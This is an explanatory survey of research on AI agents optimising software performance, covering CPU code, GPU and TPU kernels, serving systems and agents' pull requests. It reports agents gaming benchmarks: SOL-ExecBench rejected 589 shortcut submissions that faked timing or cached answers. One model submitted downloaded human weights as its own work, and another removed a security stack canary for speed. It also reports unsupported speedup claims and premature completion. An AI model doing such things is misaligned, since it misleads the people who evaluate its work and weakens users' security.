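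A second benchmark, *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compares languages. It gave 20 models 1,854 slow programs and asked for one faster replacement for each, without letting the models run anything. Six strong models produced working code on average for 85.5% of the Python tasks, 74.7% of the C++ tasks and 45.2% of the C tasks. The C tasks come from different projects, so the language may not be the only reason they are harder.

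In the headline result, GPT-5 matched or beat the reference solution on 61.6% of "comparable" tasks, which seem to be only those where the model's code worked. Qwen3.6-27B scores 39.6% on the same measure, although only 4.3% of its programs ran correctly. GPT-5's code worked on 61.8% of tasks, so it probably matched or beat the reference on about 38% of all tasks.

### Threads, locks and data races

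A thread is a stream of instructions that can run on its own core while sharing memory with other threads. Suppose a counter holds 5, and two threads each read it, add one and write the result back. If both read before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. This is called a data race. A lock prevents it by making the second thread wait, but a program gains little from extra cores if its threads spend their time waiting. It is often better to give each thread a private total and add up the totals at the end.

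If a race spoils only one run in 10,000, a hundred test runs will miss it 99% of the time.

*Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven numerical problems. Each agent had up to two hours to write a parallel C++ program in each of four systems. These were OpenMP, which uses notes in the source code to tell the compiler what can run in parallel, and the libraries HPX, StarPU and TTG. Of the four, TTG has the least public example code. Bantel and colleagues then ran the programs on new inputs with 1 to 64 threads.

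The agents used five open-weight models small enough to run on one server. The three best produced 61 correct and genuinely parallel programs out of 84. Their results depended heavily on how the work divides:

| Type of problem | Correct and parallel programs |
|---|---|
| Vector and matrix multiplication, whose pieces are independent | 34 of 36 |
| Matrix factorisation and solving equations, where some pieces must wait for others | 16 of 36 |

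A matrix factorisation program has to declare which blocks of the matrix each task reads and writes, so that the system can run the tasks in a safe order. One agent declared the variables that pointed to the blocks instead of the blocks themselves, so the system could not order the tasks correctly and the answers were wrong. Another agent's program for estimating π was correct on one thread but wrong on every larger number of threads, because converting a very large step count to a smaller number format produced zero.

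Seven programs written by Qwen3.6-35B passed every correctness check but ran nothing in parallel. Some submitted the whole calculation as a single task. Correctness tests cannot detect this, so someone has to time the program on several cores or read the code.

Being able to compile and run the code helped. Of the 108 programs that agents compiled at least once, 90 were correct, compared with 5 of the 67 they never compiled. Weaker models wrote most of the uncompiled programs, so the comparison exaggerates the effect. But in an earlier study by the same research group, *From Prompts to Performance* (2026), models had to write similar programs in one reply, and their HPX code often used outdated names. The capable agents in the later study corrected most such mistakes themselves.

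The best programs, all by Qwen3.8-27B, were about as fast as OpenBLAS and LAPACK, two standard libraries for matrix work.

| Problem | Best agent program (seconds) | Library's best time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| Cholesky factorisation | 0.246 | 0.322 |
| LU factorisation | 0.604 | 0.753 |
| Solving equations | 0.948 | 0.827 |

This is a good result for a model of that size, but the agents could call OpenBLAS for each block of the matrix. They therefore beat the library's way of dividing work between cores, not its hand-tuned inner loops. The LU comparison may also favour them, because LAPACK's usual routine swaps rows to limit rounding errors and theirs did not have to.

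Bantel and colleagues also show why speedup over a program's own single-thread time is a poor measure. Some programs that computed π used no vector instructions and took ten times as long per step, yet they scaled almost perfectly to 64 cores. The faster programs finished in a few hundredths of a second, so the fixed time needed to start the threads took up a larger share of their run time and reduced their speedup.

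### Vector instructions

A 256-bit register holds eight 32-bit numbers, and one vector instruction can add eight pairs of them at once. Compilers use these instructions automatically when they can prove that the steps of a loop do not depend on each other. Often they can't. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, include a loop that repeats this step:

a[i] = 0.75 × a[i − K] + b[i] × c[i]

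Each step of the loop needs the result from K steps earlier, or no earlier result if K is 0. If K is 8, the loop consists of eight separate chains, which fit in one vector register. The compiler doesn't know K in advance, so it has to assume that each step may depend on the one before. An agent running the Kimi-K2.7 model wrote code that processes the K chains in parallel and also splits each chain into pieces, then joins the partial results. The code ran 34.6 times as fast as the baseline.

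Vector code is hard to check because computers round after every addition, so adding numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. A test has to accept these small differences without also accepting incorrect code. Budanaz and colleagues allow an error that grows with the square root of the number of terms, because independent rounding errors partly cancel. Mistakes are also easy to miss at the ends of arrays. For example, code that processes eight numbers at a time splits an array of 1,003 numbers into 125 full groups with three left over, and loading one more full group would read past the end of the array.

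Several studies compare models with compilers:

- Budanaz and colleagues found that agents' code was up to 3.0× faster than the output of Pluto, a compiler that rearranges and parallelises loops automatically.
- *AutoVecCoder* (2026) cites a system that rewrote ordinary C loops with vector instructions and reached speedups of up to 9.4× on a standard test suite for vectorising compilers.
- *SimdBench* (2025) found that vector code written by models could beat the compiler's but did not always do so. The models did better with Intel and AMD instructions than with ARM's.
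- *Small Language Models as Compiler Experts* (2025) reports an average speedup of 7.1× for a small model and 5.2× for the GCC compiler at a high optimisation setting. The model's average includes a 43× gain on one task, and it could target GPUs, which GCC could not do in that comparison.

The first two figures are best cases, and it is easier to outperform a compiler than an expert. In Schardl's matrix example, hand-written vector code was 1.8 times as fast as the compiler's on one machine and almost 16 times as fast on another.

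### Assembly

Assembly is the human-readable form of a processor's instructions, and it lets a programmer choose each one. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave models short C programs from coding contests and the assembly that GCC produced for them at its `-O3` optimisation setting. The models had to return faster assembly in one reply, without running it. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding it for correct and faster programs.

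| Model | Programs that passed the tests | Average speedup over GCC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.0% | 1.13× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4% | 1.10× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43× |
| SuperCoder (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training) | 95.0% | 1.46× |

A failed program counts as a 1× speedup, since the user can keep GCC's version, so successful programs must have averaged about 1.8× for Claude Opus 4 and 1.5× for SuperCoder. Claude made larger changes and broke more programs. With six rounds of feedback, Claude's average rose to 1.68×. SuperCoder reached 1.93× when Wei and colleagues kept the best of eight attempts.

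Some of the gain did not come from good engineering. One of the nine kinds of change Claude made was to remove the stack canary, a value that lets a program detect when an input has overrun its memory. The program runs slightly faster and passes the same tests, but has lost a protection against attackers. An engineer who wanted that trade-off could have made it with a compiler setting.

The tests ran 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs, but they don't prove that the new assembly always gives the same answers. The method also depends on the compiler. When SuperCoder got the C source without GCC's assembly, none of its output compiled.

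### Memory layout

A simulation might store each particle as eight 4-byte numbers, such as its position, speed and mass. If a loop needs only the x positions, each 64-byte block that the processor fetches contains two useful numbers out of sixteen. Storing the x positions together makes all sixteen useful and lets a vector instruction load eight at once. But every line of code that reads a particle has to change, and a test with few particles will show no gain because they all fit in the cache.

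Agents seem less inclined than experts to make such changes. Among the 66 tasks on which Chen and colleagues found no agent that matched the expert, the best agent patch took the expert's approach on 3 of the 12 memory tasks, compared with 21 of the 31 algorithm tasks. The numbers are small and a language model assigned the labels, but the difference is large. Still, of the 32 patches that sped up the code with a different kind of change from the expert's, 11 reached at least 90% of the expert's speedup.

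It can be hard to tell when memory is limiting a program's speed. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs in the cloud, had Claude Code speed up llama.cpp, a C++ program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The agent first tried four small changes to the arithmetic in the matrix code. Their effects ranged from −2.8% to +0.9%, all within the noise. Faster arithmetic could not help because the processor was waiting for data. The program was reading a 606-megabyte model from memory about 49 times a second, or roughly 30 gigabytes a second, which was close to the machine's limit.

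The agent then merged loops that passed over the same data several times. SkyPilot reports that text generation became 15% faster on an Intel processor and 5% faster on an ARM one. The 15% is hard to believe. In that test, the original program averaged 41.4 words or word fragments a second, with a standard deviation of 19.2, and the new one averaged 47.6. The agent had estimated that matrix multiplication, which these changes did not touch, took about 95% of the time, so by Amdahl's law the possible gain was about 5%. The unmodified program had also run faster than the new one, at 48.9, in an earlier test with a different setting. A 2.5% gain in the speed of reading prompts is more credible.

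### Compiler and build settings

Build settings are the easiest kind of tuning to try, but an apparent gain from them can easily be false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to speed up Pillow by adding the `-O3` setting, but the project's normal builds were already optimised. To check such a change, an engineer has to compare it with the version that users install. Settings also apply to code that the benchmark never runs. For example, a setting that lets the compiler reorder additions can change results throughout a program.

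The compiler may also have already made the improvement an agent attempts. In SkyPilot's experiment, the agent rewrote one loop with vector instructions and stored a repeated calculation in another, but neither change helped because the compiler already made both optimisations. The agent also checked whether the build used the processor's widest vector instructions. One setting suggested it didn't, but that setting applied only to Microsoft's compiler.

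Chen and colleagues found that in three of the 66 tasks, the expert's gain came from the build. The best agent patch took a different approach from the expert's in all three.

### Rust code that beats established libraries

Woolf (2026), a data scientist, reports speedups of 2× to 20× from asking agents to keep improving code in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*. He began with UMAP, a method for reducing data with many columns to a few, which already had established Python and Rust versions. He had Claude Opus 4.5 write a new Rust version that Python programs could call.

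His first instruction was to continue until the code was as fast as it could be. Opus 4.5 adjusted a few settings, gained little and stopped. The prompt that worked told the agent to time the unmodified code, then make every benchmark at least 1.2× faster. The agent could import other libraries but could not alter the benchmarks or add "unsafe" code, and it had to continue until it ran out of ideas. It usually went well past 1.2×. The benchmarks covered several input sizes, up to 100,000 rows by 768 columns.

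Banning unsafe code gives up some speed, because Rust programmers use unsafe code to manage memory directly. But with the ban, the compiler rejects any program in which two threads could race for the same data. This spares the agent one of the hardest checks in parallel programming, and makes Rust a sensible language for agents that work unsupervised.

The changes Woolf describes early on are mostly machine-specific tuning. He had the agent use existing libraries, one for faster linear algebra and another for vector instructions. Moving the work out of Python also removes the interpreter's overhead. Later models found further gains, and his range of 2× to 20× is the cumulative result.

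These are one person's measurements on benchmarks that the agent could see. Under similar conditions, Dan Luu's regex engine looked faster than the best alternative but turned out to be ten times slower on other searches. Woolf's range of input sizes gives some protection against this. UMAP's output is also approximate, so a program can save time by refining the result less, and a timing benchmark will not show that the result is slightly worse.

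### Is specialised tuning now cheap?

Luu argues that almost anyone can now get performance work that once required a rare specialist. He quotes Michael Malis, who thinks writing the code was the real obstacle for some kinds of software. Malis's example is the just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which generates machine code for a particular task while the program runs. Many programs would benefit from one, but Malis concludes that few have one because building it was too hard to be worthwhile. His database project, pgrust, is based on the idea that language models have changed this.

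Luu's ripgrep experiment tests the argument because the mode that the agent connected compiles each search pattern into machine code. A few very simple long searches became 2–4× faster, compared with the 7% gain on representative ones. These gains were reasonable for the few sentences he typed, but it was still not the right project because, as he points out, an index of the files would help far more than a faster search.

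Luu still had to spend time on the parallel search in his AI player for the board game Azul. He considers the player the strongest in the world. About twice, the model used faulty reasoning to choose a method for dividing the search between threads. Luu then spent half an hour reading about the subject and had the agent rewrite the code. But the agent also built a tool that replays a game from its logs to reproduce threading bugs. He estimates that building the tool himself would have taken days to a week.

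Cheap attempts help less in code that experts have already tuned. SkyPilot's llama.cpp run cost $29 and took three hours, but more than 25 of its 30-odd experiments produced no useful result. When the company tried the same method on PostgreSQL, SQLite and other old projects, it found only gains within the noise. The better opportunities are probably in software that nobody had thought worth tuning.

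Low cost also makes it possible to repeat an attempt and keep the fastest version, if speed can be measured reliably. When Budanaz and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B optimise one routine 20 times with identical instructions, the speedups ranged from 0.51×, which is a slowdown, to 100×.

### One machine or many

Code tuned for one processor may run slower on another, or not at all. Budanaz and colleagues took programs that agents had optimised on an AMD chip and ran them on an Nvidia machine with 72 ARM cores. They excluded the 29% of C programs that used instructions found only on Intel and AMD processors. Of the rest, 99% still gave correct results, and the routines that sped up most on the AMD chip also tended to speed up most on the ARM machine.

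Whether 29% is a failure depends on the job. A company that runs its program on one type of server may welcome it, but the maintainers of a public library need a version for every processor their users have. An agent can write several versions if someone asks. In SkyPilot's experiment, Claude Code wrote Intel and ARM versions of its merged loops, and a plain version for other machines.

Agents struggle much more with unfamiliar processor designs. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing numerical routines for ordinary Intel processors and for the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. On the Sunway's chips, a master core controls each group of 64 computing cores, and the programmer has to move data between them explicitly.

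| Model | Correct at first attempt, Intel | Correct at first attempt, Sunway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 0% |

The two columns use different routines, 106 for Intel and 20 for Sunway, so part of the drop may come from harder problems. Li and colleagues also saw scores fall substantially on Kunpeng, an ARM processor with far more public code than Sunway.

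These models wrote their answers without running them, so they had to rely on what they had read. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the simulated chip in Anthropic's hiring test, which was also unfamiliar, but there it could time every attempt. Feedback also helped in the experiments by Budanaz and colleagues, where agents that could not get a speed score before submitting produced code about 12% slower. An agent with access to a Sunway machine would probably close much of the gap, though it would have to learn the hardware by trial and error.

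## How well do agents write code for GPUs and other AI chips?

Agents write kernels that run faster than default PyTorch code on nearly every task, and faster than a good compiler's output on about two-thirds of tasks. On eight kernels for Google's chips, the best of five agent runs was slightly ahead of experts' hand-tuned versions on average, but far behind on one kernel. There is less evidence about the larger systems that train AI models or serve them to users. In one study of 54 serving tasks, agents matched or beat the engineer on 39% to 54% of the tasks, but the models tested date from 2025.

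### Why kernels suit search

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once and can multiply matrices much faster than it can fetch them from main memory. Kernels, the programs that run on the GPU, are short, but a fast one has to avoid most of those fetches. Engineers do this by cutting the data into tiles that fit in the small on-chip memory, and by fusing operations so that one can use another's result before it leaves the chip.

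*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes the agent system that Meta uses to write kernels, and gives an example from a model that ranks adverts. The model multiplies two matrices, then multiplies the result by a third. PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write AI models, ran a separate kernel for each multiplication, and each kernel read its inputs from main memory and wrote its result back. Meta's system wrote a single kernel that kept the intermediate result on the chip, which roughly halved the memory traffic. This kernel ran two to four times as fast on the matrix sizes that most versions of the model use. The gain faded on larger sizes, so Meta uses PyTorch's kernels for those.

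Kernels suit an agent that improves code by trial and error, because a whole kernel fits in a prompt and a test takes seconds. To check a new version, the agent runs it and the old one on the same random inputs and compares the results. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 tasks for Google's TPU chips, runs each kernel 55 times and times the last 50. For a 25-millisecond kernel, that takes under a second and a half. Meta's system could therefore run a search of 300 steps on one convolution kernel, whereas Google's DuoDiscover needed more than 25 hours for each full test of a processor prefetcher. An engineer can also calculate the shortest time the chip could take, which shows how much room for improvement is left.

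The correctness checks are looser than they sound, because kernels often compute in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and tests have to accept small differences. JAXBench allows about 1%. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 10% on a few of the same tasks when testing *MaxKernel*, a Google system that writes TPU kernels. Zhao and colleagues also put agents' kernels into full training runs and found that a faster kernel doesn't always make the model faster.

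### The speed-of-light limit

NVIDIA's kernel engineers call the shortest possible running time the "speed of light". Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from NVIDIA, calculate it as

T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

A chip can compute and fetch data at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the minimum running time. One of the benchmark's tasks multiplies two matrices and adds a third. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, moving the task's data (about 126 megabytes) at 8 terabytes a second takes 0.016 milliseconds, and doing its arithmetic (about 54 billion operations) at the chip's peak rate takes 0.06 milliseconds. The minimum for this task is therefore 0.06 milliseconds.

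The simplest speed-of-light score is the share of the limit that a kernel reaches, T_SOL divided by the kernel's own time. A kernel that takes 0.12 milliseconds on this task scores 50%. SOL-ExecBench uses a different score, which also depends on a baseline:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

Here T_k is the kernel's time and T_b is the baseline's. The table shows both scores for a task with a limit of 1 millisecond and a baseline of 10 milliseconds.

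| Kernel's time | Share of the limit reached | SOL-ExecBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 5% | 0.32 |
| 10 ms (level with the baseline) | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 ms | 50% | 0.9 |
| 1 ms | 100% | 1 |

With a weak baseline, a kernel can score 0.9 while running at half the speed of light.

The limit is an estimate. The calculation uses the sizes of the matrices but not their contents, so a kernel that exploited repeated values could beat the limit. Other limits can't be reached, for example because the chip slows down to stay within its power budget.

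### Results against default PyTorch code

KernelBench (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for this field. A language model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a kernel that gives correct output and is faster than PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs each operation separately as the program reaches it. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong models at first succeeded on fewer than 20% of the tasks. KernelEvolve later produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks.

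Beating PyTorch's eager mode is weak evidence of expertise, because eager mode is slow. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on the tool that calculates NVIDIA's limits, finds that eager mode takes 4.3 times as long as the limit on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times as long on its complete networks. A kernel ten times as fast as eager mode on such a network would run at only about 18% of the maximum speed. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit.

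SOL-ExecBench has 235 tasks from 124 AI models. Lin and colleagues had several agents work independently on each task in rounds, and after each round the researchers showed all the valid solutions to the next group. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Their solutions had a median score of 0.732, measured against the original PyTorch program as the baseline. By the formula above, the median solution closed about 63% of the gap in running time between PyTorch and the limit.

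These agent-written solutions then became the benchmark's new baselines, so a later entry has to beat them to score above 0.5. A person reviews each candidate before it becomes a baseline, and there is good reason to. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, as shortcuts:

- 259 calculated in lower precision than the task specified and converted the answer back.
- 134 replaced the functions that measured the time.
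- 100 ran work on a separate queue that the timer didn't cover.
- 67 stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing.

Other shortcuts made up the rest.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six frontier coding agents on 30 operations taken from the logs of a working cluster. The agents reached at most about 10% of the hardware limit. The paper attributes the gap more to a lack of specialised knowledge than to poor coding ability. In a case study, an agent with access to a library of expert notes and reference kernels wrote kernels that matched or beat hand-tuned production ones. Without an expert's score on the same scale, we can't tell from the 10% figure how far agents trail experts.

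### How the gain shrinks against better baselines

Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, gave the same agents three kinds of starting point on an AMD MI300X chip:

- In 24 tasks, the agent had only a PyTorch program and had to write a kernel from scratch in HIP, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA language.
- In another 24, it started from a HIP kernel that a language model had drafted and people had reviewed.
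- In the other 148, it started from an existing kernel in Triton, a language in which the programmer describes blocks of data and the compiler manages the threads. Of these, 118 came from vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models.

Each agent had up to an hour per task. Younesian and colleagues then tested the kernels on input sizes that the agents had not seen. The speedups below are geometric means over the kernels that passed the original tests. The last column covers all eight combinations of agent and model.

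| Starting point | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | Still correct on unseen sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch program | 4.53× | 4.64× | 3.79× | 60–90% |
| Drafted HIP kernel | 3.31× | 2.97× | 2.28× | 94–100% |
| Existing Triton kernel | 1.30× | 1.31× | 1.06× | 91–99% |

The agents' largest speedups and least reliable code both came from the tasks with the weakest starting point. Agents that wrote a kernel from scratch often hard-coded the input sizes they could see. On the Triton tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made 86.5% of the kernels faster but doubled the speed of only 9.5%.

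KernelEvolve shows the same effect with a single kernel, a one-dimensional convolution, on five chips. Engineers know that PyTorch often runs this operation faster if they relabel the data as two-dimensional, because PyTorch then calls a better-tuned library. The paper compares the agent's kernel with both the one-dimensional and two-dimensional PyTorch versions.

| Chip | Speedup over the plain version | Speedup over the relabelled version |
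|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

On the MI350, relabelling the data gives nearly all of the gain, and an engineer can do that in a few lines of code. The agent's kernel adds the most on MTIA, Meta's own chip, which has fewer ready-made kernels.

### Chips with few ready-made kernels

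On a chip like MTIA, a kernel can be valuable without being especially fast. Meta's ranking models use more than 200 operations to prepare their data, and if the chip has no kernel for one of them, Meta has to prepare the data on separate servers. In one such setup, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds, compared with 61 when the client prepared the data itself. According to KernelEvolve, an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip, while Meta's system takes hours. These figures compare effort but not quality, because the paper's case studies time the kernels against PyTorch rather than an expert's work.

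An agent can't recall much about a chip with little public code, so it has to learn from documentation and feedback. JAXBench tested agents on writing Pallas, a language for TPU kernels that is rare in training data. With only error messages and timings to learn from, Gemini 3 Flash got 5.8% of its attempts right, compared with 37.3% when it also had selected documentation. Tschand and colleagues explain that Pallas has rules about block sizes and memory placement that the error messages don't mention, so the model couldn't work them out by trying again.

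A stronger model also helped. On a subset of five kernels, Gemini 3.1 Pro without the documentation reached a speedup of 2.43× over compiled code, compared with 1.07× for Gemini 3 Flash. With the documentation, Pro reached 3.82×.

### Results against compilers and expert kernels on TPUs

TPUs offer the clearest comparison with experts, because one benchmark includes both a strong compiler and hand-tuned kernels. Programmers usually write TPU code in JAX, a Python library, and the XLA compiler fuses the operations and arranges the data in memory. Tschand and colleagues chose large inputs on which XLA already used the chip well, so that agents could not beat the compiler just by fixing wasteful code.

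MaxKernel uses Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop that plans, writes, compiles and tests a kernel, tries different tile sizes, and profiles the result before planning the next version. The system writes the tests before the loop starts and freezes them so that the agent can't weaken them. The agent had access to documentation but not to hand-tuned kernels. A typical run of five rounds produced kernels for JAXBench that were 1.39× as fast as XLA's. Keeping the best of five runs raised this to 1.62×, and those kernels beat XLA on 34 of the 50 tasks.

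Eight of the tasks also have expert kernels from Google's Tokamax library. Most are versions of attention, the step in which a language model weighs each word of its input against the others. The table gives speedups over XLA.

| Kernel | Experts | MaxKernel, best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47× | 2.37× |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40× | 2.51× |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26× | 3.87× |
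| Sparse attention | 2.45× | 5.03× |
| Paged attention | 2.41× | 6.74× |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65× | 1.42× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 1.03× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69× | 2.39× |
| Geometric mean | 2.43× | 2.69× |

MaxKernel's kernels were about 11% faster than the experts' on average, based on each set's speedup over XLA. The paper's introduction gives different speedups over XLA, 2.32× for MaxKernel and 2.02× for the experts, which would make the lead 15%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

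The agent team's lead depends on one kernel, paged attention. Without it, the experts are ahead, 2.43× to 2.36×. Matching experts on seven kernels and tripling their speed on another is still impressive, but eight kernels are too few to show which side is better in general.

The experts' largest lead is on the ragged paged attention kernel. A serving system stores what the model has already processed for each user in scattered pages of memory, and "ragged" means that the conversations differ in length. Tschand and colleagues calculate that, for a large Llama model, this kernel can do at most 16 arithmetic operations per byte it reads, while the chip needs about 560 to keep its matrix units busy. Its speed therefore depends almost entirely on how it schedules memory reads, and an agent can learn little about that from error messages. The expert design is complex enough that a separate paper,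 *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), describes it.

Agents did worse on these eight tasks in JAXBench, which appeared only two months earlier, in July 2026. Its best method used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash and reached 1.60×, against the experts' 2.08×. It wrote no correct kernel for either kind of paged attention. But the test conditions also changed. Tokamax's sparse attention ran at 0.86× XLA's speed in JAXBench and 2.45× in MaxKernel. Tschand and colleagues attribute the low figure to a mismatch between their test data and the data pattern that Tokamax's version suits, which means a hand-tuned kernel can run slower than compiled code on inputs it wasn't tuned for.

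There was almost no room to improve matrix multiplication, because XLA's version already used the chip well. On GPUs, the hardest code to beat is in the chip makers' own libraries. *KernelArc* (2026) gave an agent eight hours and a human-written playbook for matrix multiplication. It describes this as a deliberately favourable case and does not claim that agents generally beat those libraries. Human advice seems to help, and *D2K-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which directions from experts improved agents' final kernels in a contest on NVIDIA's B200.

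### From single kernels to whole systems

Besides running kernels, a program that serves a language model, such as vLLM or SGLang, has to group requests from many users, manage memory and decide what runs next. ISO-Bench has 54 tasks from these two projects, each based on an engineer's merged change. The agent receives the code and a description of the bottleneck, and has two hours. Nangia and colleagues then measure the time to the first word of a reply, or the number of words per second, and the agent succeeds if its result is no more than 5% worse than the engineer's. They also use a language model to judge whether the agent changed the right part of the code.

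| Agent | vLLM successes (39 tasks) | SGLang successes (15 tasks) | All successes | Successes in the right part of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 22 | 7 | 54% | 41% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 13 | 12 | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in TRAE | 13 | 12 | 46% | 43% |
| GPT-5 in TRAE | 8 | 13 | 39% | 37% |

The four agents rank in almost the opposite order on vLLM and SGLang, but their results over all 54 tasks are close. Agents usually found the right part of the code. For example, GPT-5 in TRAE, an open-source harness, changed the right part of vLLM on 34 of 39 tasks, but matched the engineer on only seven of those. Finding the right code was easier than usual because the task description named the bottleneck. These results show that agents of that period struggled to carry out a fix even when they were told where the problem was.

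Some successes may also be too easy. If the engineer's change improved the measured time by less than 5%, an agent could edit the right function without making the code faster and still count as a success.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 tasks. Eleven cover single operations, five cover modules such as a training step, and nine cover complete training or serving systems. Six models worked on each task for 12 or 24 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on 17 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on six.

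Most of the study compares the models with each other. The main comparison with people is on a module that compresses a video model's memory of earlier frames. The human-designed method made this memory 6.82 times smaller on average, while Opus 5.5's made it 19.86 times smaller and gave better pictures. The gain is in memory, not speed, and Opus 5.5 was improving on a published design. In an early attempt, it downloaded the human method's trained weights and submitted them as its own, but the study's automatic reviewer rejected the submission.

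Hu and colleagues also tested whether several short runs could replace a long one. They gave Opus 5.5 and Astra the same total time, either as one run or as four runs a quarter as long, and kept the best result.

| Width of task | Best of four short runs, compared with one long run | Share of the time limit used to reach 90% of the final score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 102.6% | 24.6% |
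| Module | 96.9% | 11.5% |
| Complete system | 77.3% | 40.8% |

An agent loses nothing by restarting on a single operation, and another attempt may find a better idea. On a complete system, an agent that restarts loses what it has learned about how the parts affect each other. The first column covers only two tasks of each width, so the exact percentages matter less than the drop for systems.

Agents also made mistakes that a careful engineer would catch. Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 settings for a kernel, but every test ran the same stored version of the code. Other agents stopped too soon. GLM 5.3 Flash declared one task complete, then raised its score by another 24.8% after the harness prompted it to continue.

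*FastKernels* (2026) tested agents on writing several kernels that work together. The kernels Codex wrote in sequence ran 1.35× as fast as those it wrote separately and then combined. An agent that tunes each kernel on its own misses optimisations that span several kernels.

Agents probably perform worse on broader tasks, but the evidence is indirect. They roughly matched experts on eight TPU kernels and matched engineers on about half of ISO-Bench, but ISO-Bench tested older models, so part of that drop reflects their age. Infrathon tested the same models on tasks of every breadth, and agents took longer to get close to their best score on complete systems than on single operations or modules. But it gives no human scores for most tasks, so this doesn't show how far the agents were from expert performance. Running ISO-Bench with Opus 5.5 or Astra would separate the effect of task breadth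 from that of model age.

### Do agents replace compilers or build on them?

Machine-learning compilers such as XLA save programmers from writing kernels by hand. If agents can write a better kernel for each program, the compiler might become unnecessary. KernelEvolve's conclusion describes a future in which agents act as a universal compilation layer that adapts to new chips. This would help Meta, which uses chips from NVIDIA and AMD as well as its own, because a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and engineers have to rewrite kernels for each. Agents have also found fusions that compilers missed, as in Meta's advert-ranking model.

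All of these systems still rely on compilers to turn the agents' CUDA, HIP, Triton or Pallas code into instructions for the chip. *Ragged Paged Attention* explains that on a TPU, a Pallas kernel bypasses most of XLA but ends in the same low-level code as a program that goes through all of it, and the compiler makes its final optimisations there. Compilers also catch many errors before a kernel runs. In AgentKernelArena, the Triton kernels stayed correct on unseen sizes far more often than those the agents wrote from scratch, and Younesian and colleagues attribute part of this difference to Triton's block structure.

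Agents can also edit compiled code. *AsmEvo* (2026) describes a system that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to edit the machine instructions in compiled AMD kernels and checks each version against the original. The system needs a compiled kernel to start from, but not the source code.

The strongest argument for keeping compilers is that they need much less computing time. AsmEvo gives each kernel 12 hours on four GPUs, or 48 GPU-hours. Meta has more than 8,000 Triton kernels, so optimising all of them this way would take about 384,000 GPU-hours, and Meta would have to repeat much of that work for each new chip. A compiler handles a new program in seconds or minutes. It is also designed to preserve a program's results for every input, while tests cover only some inputs.

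Compilers have also used automatic search for years. Wang and colleagues mention Ansor, which generates many versions of a program and keeps the fast ones, but they consider such searches to need a lot of computation. Agents search more flexibly because they can read documentation and propose changes that no compiler rule covers.

For now it makes sense to use a compiler for most code and agents for the few kernels that take up much of the running time. That would change if agents became cheap enough to run on every program or began improving the compilers. A better compiler rule would speed up thousands of programs at once, but nearly all the studies above measure agents one kernel at a time.

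## What do agents' optimisations look like in working projects?

In public projects, agents propose much the same kinds of optimisation as people do, but maintainers merge fewer of the agents' proposals. When researchers reran a sample of the changes, many did not produce the promised speedup. Agents have a better record at Google, where a profiler helps choose the code to change and engineers approve every edit. One such system has saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores.

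### Agents' and people's pull requests compared

Peng and colleagues compared 324 performance pull requests from agents with 83 from people. Both groups mostly changed how a program uses memory or which algorithm it runs. The mix of optimisation types did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.636; if the true mixes were the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time).

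Agents and people differed more in the evidence they offered. Agents reported checking that the change improved performance in 45.7% of their requests, and people did so in 63.6%. The agents' checks were usually arguments from the code, for example that the new method takes fewer steps, while people more often ran a benchmark. One agent claimed a 7,400× speedup without benchmark code to support it.

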